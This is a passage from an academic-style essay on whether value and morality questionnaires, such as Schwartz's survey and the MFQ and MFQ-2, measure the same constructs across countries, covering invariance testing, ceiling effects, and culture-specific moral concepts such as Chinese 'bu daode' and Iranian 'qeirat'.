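For example, suppose a survey asks two yes/no questions, whether parents deserve respect and whether they deserve obedience. In one country, 60% of people say yes to respect and 50% say yes to obedience. The correlation between the two answers can be anywhere from −0.82 to 0.82, depending on how much the two groups overlap. In another country, the figures are 99% and 89%, and the correlation can only be between −0.04 and 0.29. Out of 100 people there, one rejects respect and 11 reject obedience. Even if the one is among the 11, the other ten accept respect but reject obedience,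 which keeps the correlation low.

These are only the limits, so it helps to look at a typical case as well. Assume that people have some inclination to agree with each statement, that inclinations are normally distributed, and that people answer yes when their inclination passes a threshold. Let the two inclinations correlate at 0.5 in every country, and let countries differ only in how strong the average inclination is. The answers then correlate as follows:

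| Share answering yes to each statement | Variance of each answer | Correlation between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The correlation falls by more than half, although people understand the questions in exactly the same way throughout.

A uniform fall like this wouldn't necessarily break metric invariance, because the model allows the spread of the latent variable to differ between countries and can attribute smaller covariances to a smaller spread. But metric invariance can fail when items are at different distances from the ceiling. Suppose that in country A 50% endorse obedience and 80% endorse respect, and that people in country B hold parents in higher regard, so that 90% endorse obedience. The same shift in inclination takes respect to 98%. In the usual linear model, the loading for respect is then 0.70 times the loading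 for obedience in A but only 0.24 times in B. The averages don't fit equal intercepts either. Going by the loadings in A, respect should rise by 28 percentage points when obedience rises by 40, but it rises by only 18. The loadings and the intercepts therefore both look unequal even though neither question is biased.

Welzel is therefore right that a linear model can fail an invariance test for purely arithmetical reasons. Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models estimate the thresholds and the correlation between the inclinations, so they would recover the correlation of 0.5 in all three rows of the table. This removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 1,000 with 98% agreement, about 20 people reject each statement and only about three reject both, so the estimated correlation depends heavily on those three.

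In their rejoinder, Welzel and colleagues say they have proved mathematically that non-invariance is an artifact of differing group averages on closed scales. The example above supports only the weaker claim that differing averages can produce non-invariance. Whether they did so in a given survey is an empirical question, and for emancipative values the evidence suggests they were not the only cause. Nine of the twelve items have ordered answer categories, and Sokolov used an estimator designed for such data, but configural invariance still failed. Some of his loadings were also negative, whereas a ceiling pulls a positive correlation toward zero without reversing it. However, he had to leave out several items in certain zones to get the model to run, which may well have been because too few people there disagreed.

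This statistical dispute can be settled separately for each survey. Researchers whose linear model fails an invariance test can refit it, treating the responses as ordered categories, and see how much of the non-invariance disappears.

### Prediction as a test of comparability

Welzel wants to replace invariance tests with what he calls a consequentialist view, which treats measures as equivalent whenever they produce the same outcomes. The index does very well by this standard, since according to Welzel and Inglehart, their value measures explain 60% to 80% of the differences between countries on several dozen indicators of development, cultural legacy and institutional performance. They also argue that items that correlate weakly among individuals correlate strongly among countries because most error in survey answers is random and averages out over a national sample.

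Sokolov agrees that random individual error averages out, but points to errors that everyone in a country shares. If $\eta$ is what people really think and $u_g$ is the error common to country $g$, the average answer is

$$\bar{y}_g = \bar{\eta}_g + u_g,$$

and no number of extra respondents will remove $u_g$. He imagines two countries that approve equally of something and answer on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country like extreme answers, their average will be close to 4. If people in the other avoid extremes, theirs will be close to 3.

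Shared errors can also inflate correlations between countries. Suppose they account for half of the variance between countries on each of two survey measures and are unrelated to what people really think. The observed correlation will then be the average of the true correlation and the correlation between the errors. A true correlation of 0.3 and an error correlation of 0.9 would give 0.6, twice the true figure. If the errors on the two measures were unrelated to each other, the result would be 0.15, so Sokolov goes too far when he says that this kind of bias always raises the correlation. In the one case he could check with real data, correcting the choice scores changed their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country only slightly, from −0.50 to −0.44.

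The index's correlations with facts that don't come from surveys are harder to explain away. A translator's choice of words has no effect on national income, so translation errors would normally weaken the index's correlation with income. Errors strengthen the correlation only if they vary with development, as in the earlier case of readier agreement in poorer countries. Meuleman and colleagues base their objection to validation by prediction on this possibility, and they present two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. Welzel and colleagues answer that non-invariance does not harm the explanatory power of their index. That doesn't meet the objection, because errors that vary with development would increase that power.

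Rudnev also worries about circularity. A researcher who keeps an index because it correlates with GDP cannot then use it to test whether values depend on GDP. Choosing the index based on its correlation with one outcome and testing it on another would help only if the two outcomes are not closely related, but many measures of development are.

Prediction can also check a ranking only coarsely. A correlation of 0.83 leaves the typical country more than half a standard deviation from the regression line, so one awkward translation could push a country up by a third of a standard deviation and hardly anyone would notice in a scatterplot of 60 countries. High correlations are decent evidence that the index captures something real about broad differences between societies, but little evidence of whether Poland really scores higher than Germany.

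### Averaging items that disagree

The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, make a case that doesn't depend on treating values as sums. They accept the factor model and ask what happens to a group comparison when invariance fails. Each item's gap between two countries is an overall difference plus a departure specific to that item. Scalar invariance means there are no departures. If there are some, the overall difference still exists as an average, just as a drug can have an average effect even though it helps some patients more than others.

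Without invariance, there is no unique answer, because researchers have to decide how to weight the items. In the earlier example of three tradition items, countries A and B differed by 0, 0 and 0.6. Equal weights give an overall difference of 0.2, while the alignment method gives zero. The item differences are consistent with two explanations. If the third item is a bad translation, zero is correct. But if people in B really are more attached to customs, and customs belong to what we mean by tradition, 0.2 is the better answer.

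Robitzsch and Lüdtke conclude that each statistical remedy relies on an assumption that researchers usually can't check against the data. Partial invariance and alignment assume a few large departures from invariance, while the Bayesian version of approximate invariance assumes many small ones that follow a normal distribution. With only a few items per value, researchers are unlikely to find out which is true. Robitzsch and Lüdtke also object that partial invariance may compare different pairs of countries on different items. They would rather keep all the items in every comparison, even though they know the model is then slightly wrong.

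They suggest treating the disagreement between items as an extra source of uncertainty. For the tradition scale, the gaps of 0, 0 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.35, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.2. That is more than five times the sampling error with 1,000 respondents per country. A researcher who reported a difference of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2 would not claim that B is more traditional, and would not need a pass-or-fail test to reach that conclusion. Three items give only a rough estimate of the standard error, and like most invariance tests, the method misses any response habit that shifts all the items equally.

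Their position is milder than their title suggests. They still want translations to be equivalent, and they consider invariance tests useful for screening items. But they object to removing an item on statistical grounds alone, without an argument that the difference is unrelated to the trait. Part of the statistical dispute therefore becomes a dispute about what belongs to a value again.

Bratt compared simple country averages for social and political trust with scores from a model that allows for non-invariance, using 11 rounds of the European Social Survey (546,954 respondents in 39 countries). The two were practically indistinguishable, although the simple averages made the results look more certain than they were. This finding is about trust and may not carry over to tradition or purity. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either is right, because a national habit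 of giving high answers would raise both.

Bratt also quotes the psychologists Funder and Gardiner, who in 2024 called the "prohibitionist tone" of the invariance literature unhelpful, unscientific and discouraging. They worry that a strict rule could make psychology more WEIRD, because researchers who collect data in several countries face an objection that those who study only students on their own campus never face. They are right about how journals treat such work, but this doesn't bear on whether a particular difference between countries is real.

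*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) traces the strictness of the rule to psychometricians, who developed invariance testing largely to make the selection of students and employees fair. In selection, any influence of group membership on a score is a nuisance, but researchers who compare cultures want to study that influence. According to the article, if they drop every item that works differently across countries, they may remove the culture they set out to study. This is a good argument against deleting items automatically, but it doesn't apply to translation errors, which are a nuisance in comparisons of countries too.

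### Finding the cause of a failed test

Both camps mostly treat a failed invariance test as an obstacle to comparing groups, but they disagree about whether to go ahead anyway. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, suggest that researchers seldom run the tests partly because a failure doesn't tell them why invariance doesn't hold. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* develops this into a different approach, in which researchers treat non-invariance as a finding about the construct or its measurement and try to explain it.

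The tool is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. For a survey item about tradition, one arrow runs from country to how much people value tradition, and another runs from how much they value it to their answer. If these are the only arrows, country affects the answer only through how much people value tradition, and the item is invariant. A failed test means that country also affects the answer in some other way. The researcher's job is to propose a variable that explains this other effect, measure it if possible and include it in the model.

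*Don't let MI be misunderstood* applies this to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Suppose a survey includes both "customs deserve respect" and "customs hold people back", and one respondent's habit of agreeing adds 0.3 to every answer. When the researcher reverses the scoring of the second statement, its error becomes −0.3, and the two errors cancel in the average. The researcher can use the average before reversing to gauge the habit, because somebody who agrees with both statements is probably agreeing out of habit. The researcher can then add acquiescence to the graph, with an arrow from country and arrows to both answers, and compare countries with its influence removed.

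Other causes are harder to isolate. A survey in which every country has its own language can't separate the effects of translation from those of culture, but an experiment could, for instance by giving bilingual people the questionnaire in a randomly chosen language. The correction also depends on the graph being right. Suppose people in one country agree with statements because they think it rude to contradict an interviewer. A researcher who regards this politeness as a response habit will remove it from the scores. But if it is part of valuing tradition, as another researcher may think, the correction removes some of the difference the survey was supposed to measure.

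## The case for each culture's own moral concepts

Cultural psychologists and many anthropologists object that researchers run invariance tests only after someone has chosen the categories and written the items, usually with their own society in mind. An imported scale can then pass every test and still leave out what people in the second country care about, as in the earlier example of the duties of a good son or daughter.

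Suppose that the duty consists of affection and material support, which vary independently and count equally, and that the imported scale covers only affection. Even if the scale measures affection without error, its scores will correlate with the full duty at only 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so account for only half of the variation in the duty. Two countries that differ only in how much they expect children to pay for their parents would get the same average score.

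### From phonemes to derived etics

The terms used in this dispute, "etic" and "emic", come from linguistics. Phonetics describes the sounds that people make in any language, while phonemics identifies which differences between sounds matter to the speakers of one language. The difference between r and l matters in English because it distinguishes words such as "rip" and "lip". A Scottish r and a London r also sound different, but English speakers treat them as the same. In 1954 the linguist Kenneth Pike dropped the "phon-" from "phonetic" and "phonemic" and applied the distinction to all human behavior. As Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) explain in *Emic and etic*, an etic description uses a classification that the researcher drew up in advance to apply to any culture. An emic description uses the distinctions that members of one culture treat as significant, whether or not they are aware of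 them. For example, killing a fly is trivial in one place and may have moral implications in another.

Pike wanted researchers to use both emic and etic categories, with the etic ones helping them begin to study an unfamiliar culture. But he also thought scientists' categories had no special status and were only the emic categories of the scientific community. If he was right, "care" and "purity" are concepts that came naturally to a group of mostly American psychologists. A good factor analysis in other countries would show that answers to questions in those terms correlate in a similar pattern there, but not that people there would have chosen those terms.

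The anthropologist Marvin Harris disagreed, citing farmers in southern India who said they fed male and female calves equally. Male calves were much more likely to die, which the farmers attributed to males being weaker. Hindu custom prohibited slaughter, and the farmers had no use for male draft animals. Harris concluded that they were starving the males by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. A researcher who used only the farmers' own concepts would have missed this. However, Harris was explaining why calves died, and people's own concepts deserve more weight when the question is what they value.

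John Berry, in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics* (1989), tried to reconcile psychologists who study one culture intensively with those who compare many. He argued that researchers have to start with a concept from their own culture, which becomes an imposed etic when they apply it to another. A standard example is grading moral reasoning in other societies by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which he worked out with American boys. The researchers then study the second culture in its own terms and compare the two accounts. Any overlap is a derived etic, and they can compare the cultures only where they find one.

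### What Chinese speakers call immoral

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) asked 609 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to describe what a "really immoral" person does, without first defining immorality. They sorted the 1,259 examples into 46 categories. Killing was among the ten most common in both Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. They often mentioned spitting in the street, which Canadian and Australian students almost never mentioned.

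They then showed 26 of the behaviors to 480 new students, who could call each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The percentages who chose "immoral" for these two acts were:

| | Beijing | Canada and Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Spitting on a public street | 70% | 11% |
| Killing a person | 42% | 81% |

The other 58% of the Beijing students called killing wrong but didn't think "immoral" was the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest this may be because the students regard killing as a matter for the law.

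In a third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilized each act was. American and Chinese participants largely agreed about harm, and their average ratings correlated at 0.80. But the share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its harmfulness and 0.75 with its incivility. For Chinese participants, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.83. Most of the disagreement was therefore about which acts the word "immoral" covers.

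On a questionnaire that asks only how immoral various harmful acts are, Chinese respondents would score lower and look morally lax. If they rated all the acts lower by similar amounts, an invariance test could fail to detect the mistake, just as it can fail to detect a habit of agreeing with every statement. Adding spitting and littering would expose the problem, but a researcher would have to know that these acts matter to think of adding them.

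All of this depends on the Chinese translation of "immoral", *bu daode*. Buchtel and colleagues checked the translation against dictionaries and official usage, and with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 who had to supply their own translation, 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant. The other 31 all preferred *bu daode* to a word closer to "evil". Hong Kong participants in the main studies also answered in Chinese, yet their use of "immoral" differed from the Western students' by only 14 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for Beijing. This suggests that the choice of word isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is limited because students in Hong Kong also learn English and may have come to use *bu daode* the way English speakers use "immoral".

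Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, built on these results but concluded that the dictionaries are wrong. They argued that "immoral" gets part of its meaning from a contrast with bad manners, so a translation should preserve that contrast. They asked 349 people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list either immoral or uncultured behaviors (*bu wenming* in Chinese). Among the ten most common behaviors on each list, the two American lists shared one (stealing), the two Lithuanian lists shared three, and the two Chinese lists shared seven.

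They also tried two other Chinese terms on new participants:

| Term | Rough meaning | Most common examples | Overlap with the American top ten for "immoral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bu daode* | The usual translation of "immoral" | Being loud in public (49%), littering (47%), spitting (42%) | 2 of 10 |
| *Bu lunli* | Against proper human relations | Insulting others (25%), fighting (23%) | 2 of 10 |
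| *Bu hefa* | Unlawful | Stealing (88%), rape (40%), killing (33%) | 4 of 10 |

The closest Chinese match for "immoral" is the word for "unlawful", which does not mean the same thing. Dranseika and colleagues suggest that Chinese has separate categories for public propriety, for duties to family and other particular people, and for the law, and that the English word covers some of each.

These lists came from only 50 to 60 people per term, and the Americans were about ten years older on average than the Chinese group. Free lists also record what comes to mind first, which may differ from what people condemn most. In *Moralization East and West*, the same three researchers avoided the problem with the word by asking participants to judge descriptions of transgressions. According to Dranseika and colleagues, Chinese participants were still more likely than Americans to treat breaches of convention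 as moral wrongs, which makes it less likely that the difference is only one of vocabulary. Buchtel (2023), in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, says the Chinese concept is about coarse character, with violent harm counted as criminal.

### Values that imported surveys missed

The best-known attempt to start from another culture's values is the Chinese Value Survey. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael Bond asked Chinese scholars to list their culture's basic values, and he and his collaborators turned the list into a 40-item survey for students in 22 countries. The countries differed on four dimensions. Three correlated with dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had already found in a survey of IBM employees. The fourth, which Bond's team called Confucian work dynamism, set thrift and persistence against respect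 for tradition and concern for face. It matched none of Hofstede's dimensions but correlated with economic growth, and Hofstede later added it to his own list as long-term orientation.

Countries far from China differed on this dimension too, so Western researchers could have found it if they had asked the right questions. In Berry's terms, the Chinese survey was also an imposed etic, because it applied questions developed in China to other countries. None of its dimensions corresponded to Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance, a society's discomfort with ambiguity, so a survey from any one place will probably miss something.

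Honor is harder to spot as a gap because English has a word for it. In a 2020 study of moral values in Iran that included interviews, Mohammad Atari, Jesse Graham and Morteza Dehghani identified a set of values called *qeirat*, which concerns guarding and protecting female relatives, one's partner, the wider family and the country. They argued that it was a moral foundation beyond the five in the MFQ. Suppose annotators have only those five labels and read about a man defending his sister's reputation against gossip. One might choose loyalty because she is family, another purity because the gossip is about sex, and a third care because she is suffering. They would appear to disagree even if all three thought the story was about *qeirat*.

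Filial piety appears more or less important depending on which word a researcher uses for "immoral". In the lists above, only 4 of 57 people gave failing to provide for one's parents as an example of *bu daode*, and unfilial conduct in general was not among the common answers. For *bu lunli*, 10 of 52 people named unfilial conduct. Filial piety also has parts that Western questionnaires separate. The psychologists Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford, who studied it in Taiwan, distinguish a reciprocal form, based on gratitude and affection, from an authoritarian form, based on obedience to one's role. The first resembles the MFQ's care category and the second its authority category.

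### Family authority and institutional authority

A text-labeling scheme that takes its categories from a questionnaire has the same problems. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, found this while studying how language models judge dilemmas in English and Chinese. Their data were 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection. Five models from 2025 (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) scored each story from −2 to 2 on the six concerns of the MFQ-2, and the researchers used the median score.

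The scores for authority differed unexpectedly between the two collections. Li and colleagues investigated and found that the Reddit stories were mostly about parents, siblings and in-laws, while the Chinese ones were mostly about workplaces, civic rules and professional ethics. Because the label "authority" covered both kinds, they split it into family and institutional authority, citing the Confucian distinction between filial piety (*xiao*) and loyalty (*zhong*), as well as cross-national surveys that treat families and organizations separately.

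Qwen3-235B then classified each story by its main kind of authority. Family stories kept their authority score under the family heading and got zero under the institutional heading, while workplace stories got the reverse. Mixed or unclear stories kept the score under both headings. The split required no new moral ratings.

To check whether this helped, Li and colleagues used the scores to predict language models' verdicts on the stories. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen condemned story above a randomly chosen excused one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

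| | Six concerns | Seven, with authority split |
|---|---|---|
| English stories and reasoning | 0.764 | 0.768 |
| Chinese stories and reasoning | 0.778 | 0.782 |

The gain of 0.004 means the prediction correctly ranks about four more pairs in every thousand. Li and colleagues note that the gain was the same in both languages and take this as a sign that the split removed a confound. I wouldn't put much weight on a difference this small. Noise in the scores may have limited the gain, since on 40 deliberately difficult cases the models' median authority scores correlated at only 0.20 with the average of two human raters.

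A better reason for the split is that it can reveal differences a single score would obscure. For example, gpt-oss-20b was more lenient when family authority was prominent in a story, whereas most other models were harsher. This difference would be worth knowing even if it hardly improved the overall prediction of verdicts.

Li and colleagues also defend applying Western categories to Chinese judgments, on the grounds that the categories predict verdicts about as well in Chinese as in English. But language models produced both the verdicts and the scores, so the comparison provides little evidence about what Chinese people care about. A set of categories can also predict verdicts fairly well while leaving out a concern entirely.

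### Can researchers compare cultures on local concepts?

The main objection to purely local categories is that they rule out comparison. If Iranians answer questions about *qeirat* and Chinese people answer questions about *xiao*, the two groups' scores can't be compared. Even saying that both concepts concern the family requires a category that isn't specific to either culture. It is also unclear how local the categories should be. In the first study by Buchtel and colleagues, students in Beijing and Shanghai differed noticeably in their examples of immorality, while Canadians and Australians gave similar ones, so a single "Chinese concept" may be too broad.

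Schwartz has a good defence of universal categories. He defines values as goals, and people can pursue the same goal through very different acts. His theory places politeness under conformity, the goal of restraining actions that upset others. Someone in Beijing who calls spitting immoral may therefore be expressing a value that Canadians also hold but would express differently, so findings about the word "immoral" don't refute his theory.

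Schwartz also invited researchers in 18 countries to add values that mattered locally and seemed to be missing from his survey. The added items correlated with the existing values to which the researchers had assigned them in advance, and no new value emerged. This is fairly strong evidence against a large gap in his circle. But the categories may still be too broad for some purposes, since an item can correlate with tradition or power as expected and still have a meaning that is lost in the average. Face, for instance, became a separate value only in the 2012 revision.

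Combined designs are meant to allow comparison without letting one culture set all the questions. The simplest design gives everyone a core set of items and adds others that make sense only in particular cultures. Researchers can test the core items for invariance, compare averages on them, and use the local items to study people within each country. A comparison on the core items covers only what the cultures share, so it will understate differences that lie in the local items.

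Fanny Cheung and her colleagues developed the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory in the 1990s, drawing on Chinese novels, proverbs and everyday descriptions of people as well as the psychological literature. The inventory includes familiar traits alongside concerns such as harmony, face and *renqing*, the exchange of favors according to one's relationships. Several of these concerns formed a factor, interpersonal relatedness, that fell outside the Big Five, the standard Western model of personality traits. When the researchers gave the inventory to people outside China, including American students, they found a similar factor. A concept that began as local could therefore be used to compare cultures. The original inventory had no good counterpart to openness, one of the Big Five, and Cheung's group added scales for it in the revision.

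### Changing the labeling scheme

*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that task instructions impose the social categories of WEIRD countries on annotators elsewhere, who rarely have a way to question the labels or suggest revisions.

Adding a "none of these" option is the easiest remedy. The Beijing students had a similar option, "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", which 58% of them chose for killing. If they could only have answered "immoral" or "not wrong at all", most would presumably have picked "immoral", and the difference from the Western students would have largely disappeared. If annotators in a labeling project choose "none of these" for 5% of texts in one country and 30% in another, the categories probably fit the second country worse, even if annotators agree well on the other texts. Some annotators will use the option to skip difficult texts,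 so it helps to ask what label they would have wanted.

Annotators could also describe a text in their own words before they see any categories. Someone who reads about the man tending his family's graves might write *xiao* before choosing between "tradition" and "care". Somebody still has to sort these descriptions, which brings the researchers' categories back in. In the study by Buchtel and colleagues, for example, the 46 categories came from discussions between the first author and trilingual assistants. But the original words remain in the data, so other researchers can sort them differently.

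Projects could then record local labels alongside the shared ones. An annotator would mark the story as *xiao* and also as either "care" or "authority". Researchers could study *xiao* where people use the concept and compare countries on the shared labels. But adding labels leaves fewer examples of each and creates more borderline cases, so a local label is worth adding mainly where free descriptions keep mentioning the same concept or where many texts get "none of these".

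## Do moral questionnaires keep their structure across countries?

Researchers use the categories of moral foundations theory to score people, label texts and describe language models, so the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is the main test case for measurement invariance outside Schwartz's values. The original MFQ has 30 items, six for each of its five foundations, and a short form has 20. In both, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments for half the items and how much they agree with a statement for the other half.

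Jesse Graham and colleagues published the MFQ in 2011, using volunteers who had come to YourMorals.org to explore their own morals. All of them answered in English, and about 95% came from Western democracies. Five factors fitted their answers better than one or two, and Asian participants scored higher on loyalty and purity than Western ones. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the MFQ-2, warns that people who visit a Western academic website and answer in English probably don't represent Asia. Its co-authors include Haidt and Graham, two founders of the theory behind the MFQ.

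### Black and White students in the United States

The MFQ can lack invariance even when it isn't translated. In 2016 Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues tested it on Black and White American college students. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that moral foundations theory did not replicate well among Black participants. The model with all five foundations fit poorly. When the researchers tested each foundation separately, they found metric invariance (which they called factorial) but not scalar invariance. They got the same result in a second sample of 490 people, about 64% of them Black.

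The two groups' averages therefore can't be compared, but relations with other variables can. Conservatism was more weakly related to authority and purity among Black participants than among White ones. The loadings were equal, so this difference probably doesn't come from the purity items measuring purity less well in one group. But the MFQ's invariance doesn't guarantee that "conservative" means the same thing to both groups. In the second sample, the researchers replaced a single question about conservatism with four and found the same pattern, but this addresses the problem only if those four questions work alike in both groups.

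### Five factors in 27 countries, or in 30

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier of the University of Oregon published a much harder test of the MFQ in 2020. They used short-form responses collected in 2012 from 8,055 university students in 27 countries, who answered in an official language of their country. They split the countries at random into three sets of nine, with every major region represented, so that they could adjust the model on one set and check it on the next.

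The five-factor model failed in all nine countries of the first set, including the United States and Germany. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1. A real correlation can't exceed 1, and such an estimate usually means that the two factors can't be distinguished in the data.

Iurino and Saucier then pooled the data from the nine countries, after removing differences in national averages, and looked for the five factors closest to Graham's. Only about half of the 20 items loaded mainly on the foundation they were written for. The item on compassion loaded with fairness, and the one on betraying one's group loaded with purity. A looser model based on these results ran in six of the nine countries in the second set, but in only two of nine in the third. Even in those six countries, CFI was 0.870 at the configural level, 0.819 with equal loadings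 and 0.621 with equal intercepts. Iurino and Saucier concluded that five factors were too many for the data.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019), in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same short form in 30 societies. They found five factors in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but the loadings differed, so the questionnaire showed configural but not metric invariance.

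The questionnaire can't explain the disagreement, and fit cut-offs probably explain little of it, because Iurino and Saucier's original model failed before it produced a usable fit to judge. A likelier reason is that they required the model to work in each country separately, whereas Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs. Factors can look separate in a bloc even if they don't in any of its countries. Suppose that loyalty and authority correlate perfectly within every country, that national averages on the two are unrelated, and that differences between countries make up 20% of the variance of each. In the pooled data, the correlation will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the two will look like separate factors. Pooling also makes estimates more stable. Iurino and Saucier had between 139 and 411 students per country. In samples that small, a true correlation of 0.95 would be estimated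 above 1 quite often, but hardly often enough to explain nine failures out of nine unless several foundations were nearly indistinguishable.

Atari and colleagues object to the WEIRD and non-WEIRD blocs for another reason. They prefer a continuous index of cultural distance from the United States, on which 0 means identical. Mexico scores 0.077, France 0.079 and Egypt 0.234. A non-WEIRD bloc would group Mexico with Egypt, although by this index Mexico is about as close to the United States as France is.

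The two teams also used different standards for success. Doğruyol and colleagues asked whether the theory's categories exist in both blocs, so they counted the five factors as stable even though the loadings differed. Iurino and Saucier asked whether researchers could compare countries' scores. The two studies hardly conflict on that question, because the unequal loadings Doğruyol and colleagues found rule out comparing the blocs' averages and make correlations with other variables hard to compare.

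The failure in Iurino and Saucier's study may be partly due to how they gave the questionnaire. Everyone saw the items in the same order, so some items may have correlated only because they were next to each other and shared a format. The short form has only two items per foundation in each format, too few to separate the effect of the format from that of the foundation. But other questionnaires did better with the same respondents. The Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works, produced impossible estimates in only two countries. An international team developed that survey from the start, and Iurino and Saucier recommend developing moral questionnaires the same way.

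In the 2020 study that described *qeirat*, the original MFQ did not reach even configural invariance between Iran and the United States. The researchers also had trouble translating an item about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural".

### How the MFQ-2 came about

Atari and colleagues started again with new items. They dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the scales' reliability, and wrote 116 statements that respondents rate from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". They then cut the list in four rounds:

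| Items at the start | Where tested | Participants | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | United States, India | 840 | 90 |
| 90 | United States, India, Iran | 971 | 71 |
| 71 | United States, Ecuador, China | 1,549 | 50 |
| 50 | 19 further nations | 3,902 | 36 |

The researchers included Iran because the original questionnaire had worked so badly there, and chose the third group of countries to be as culturally distant from each other as practical. The project covered 25 populations, including those in a final study of how the new scores relate to other measures. Using international input to write the items is a real improvement on writing them for Americans and translating them later, but the researchers fixed the six foundations in advance, so the categories remained etic.

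Fairness became two foundations, equality and proportionality, because the word covers two ideas that can conflict. One equality item is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money. One proportionality item is that people who work harder should end up with more. Someone who accepts only the first wants a different society from someone who accepts only the second, though both care about fairness. Critics had also complained that the theory neglected equality, and earlier research had found that beliefs about equality and merit could be measured separately.

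The 19-nation data support splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. The two correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If they were combined into a single fairness score, two countries could get the same average even if one scored high on equality and low on proportionality and the other did the reverse. A text labeled "fairness" is ambiguous in a similar way, because the annotator could have meant either one.

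### Invariance of the MFQ-2 in 19 nations

The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.896 and an RMSEA of 0.052 across the 19 nations, which Atari and colleagues regard as strong evidence of configural invariance. The CFI is just short of the usual 0.90. They then used the alignment method instead of requiring exactly equal loadings and intercepts. All loadings were equal except for three on purity. With six items in 19 nations, each foundation has 114 intercepts, of which the following were unequal:

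| Foundation | Unequal intercepts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

Atari and colleagues accept up to 25% unequal parameters and conclude that researchers can compare national averages on every foundation except purity, where they advise caution. Loyalty had 28 unequal intercepts, and one more would have put it over the limit, at 25.4%. Purity would also pass if loadings and intercepts were counted together, since 48 of its 228 parameters (21%) are unequal. It makes more sense to treat the table as a ranking, with the care foundation the safest to compare and purity the least safe, than to draw a line between loyalty and purity. The percentages also don't show how large the differences are.

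Atari and colleagues trace the problem with purity mostly to Argentina, where six intercepts differed, and Chile, where four did. Those are only 10 of the 45 intercepts that differed, so the problem must be more widespread. Argentina's case is still serious because, if every purity item there has its own intercept, the method has no sound item left for comparing the country's average with others.

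The worst item, which compares the human body to a temple with something sacred inside, loads more strongly on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21) in the pooled data. The items on chastity and on virginity until marriage have purity loadings of 0.84 and 0.79, while those on natural medicines and foul language are below 0.30. The purity factor therefore mainly measures sexual restraint. Similarly, three loyalty items about one's country have loadings of 0.70 to 0.83, while one about a sports team has a loading of only 0.10. Someone who labels a story about standing by a friend "loyalty" is using the word for something broader than the questionnaire measures.

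The results might look worse elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the researchers used the 19-nation data to discard the last 14 items, partly because those items loaded on more than one foundation, and then tested the remaining 36 on the same data. A new sample would probably fit somewhat worse. Second, the study needed only six languages for its 19 nations, which made it a far easier test of translation than Schwartz's latest questionnaire, which has 32 language versions.

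### Newer tests, from Ghana to Turkey

*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) examined the MFQ-2 among 1,049 trainee teachers at one university in Ghana, who answered in English in 2022. The six-factor model fitted well (CFI = 0.980, RMSEA = 0.043). Purity again had the lowest reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.58.

The study also tested two broader categories that many researchers use to summarize the foundations. "Individualizing" foundations, here care and equality, protect persons. "Binding" foundations, here the other four, hold groups together. The model with these categories fitted about as well as the one without them, but in Ghana the two categories correlated at 0.97, so they were practically the same factor. The original MFQ had shown something similar in Iran, where the foundations formed one dense network, whereas in the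 United States care and fairness were separate from loyalty, authority and purity. Subtracting a country's "individualizing" score from its "binding" score may therefore give a result that has a clear meaning in the United States but almost none in Ghana.

The researchers tested invariance only between men and women, and found it at every level, including equal error variances. This permits comparisons between the sexes among these students, but not between Ghana and other countries, which would require including answers from a second country in the same model.

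The article also summarizes two other recent validations. One supported the six foundations in Turkey. The other supported them in the United States and Britain, but only after splitting loyalty into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation. That split is consistent with the lopsided loadings above.

### Groups within Sweden

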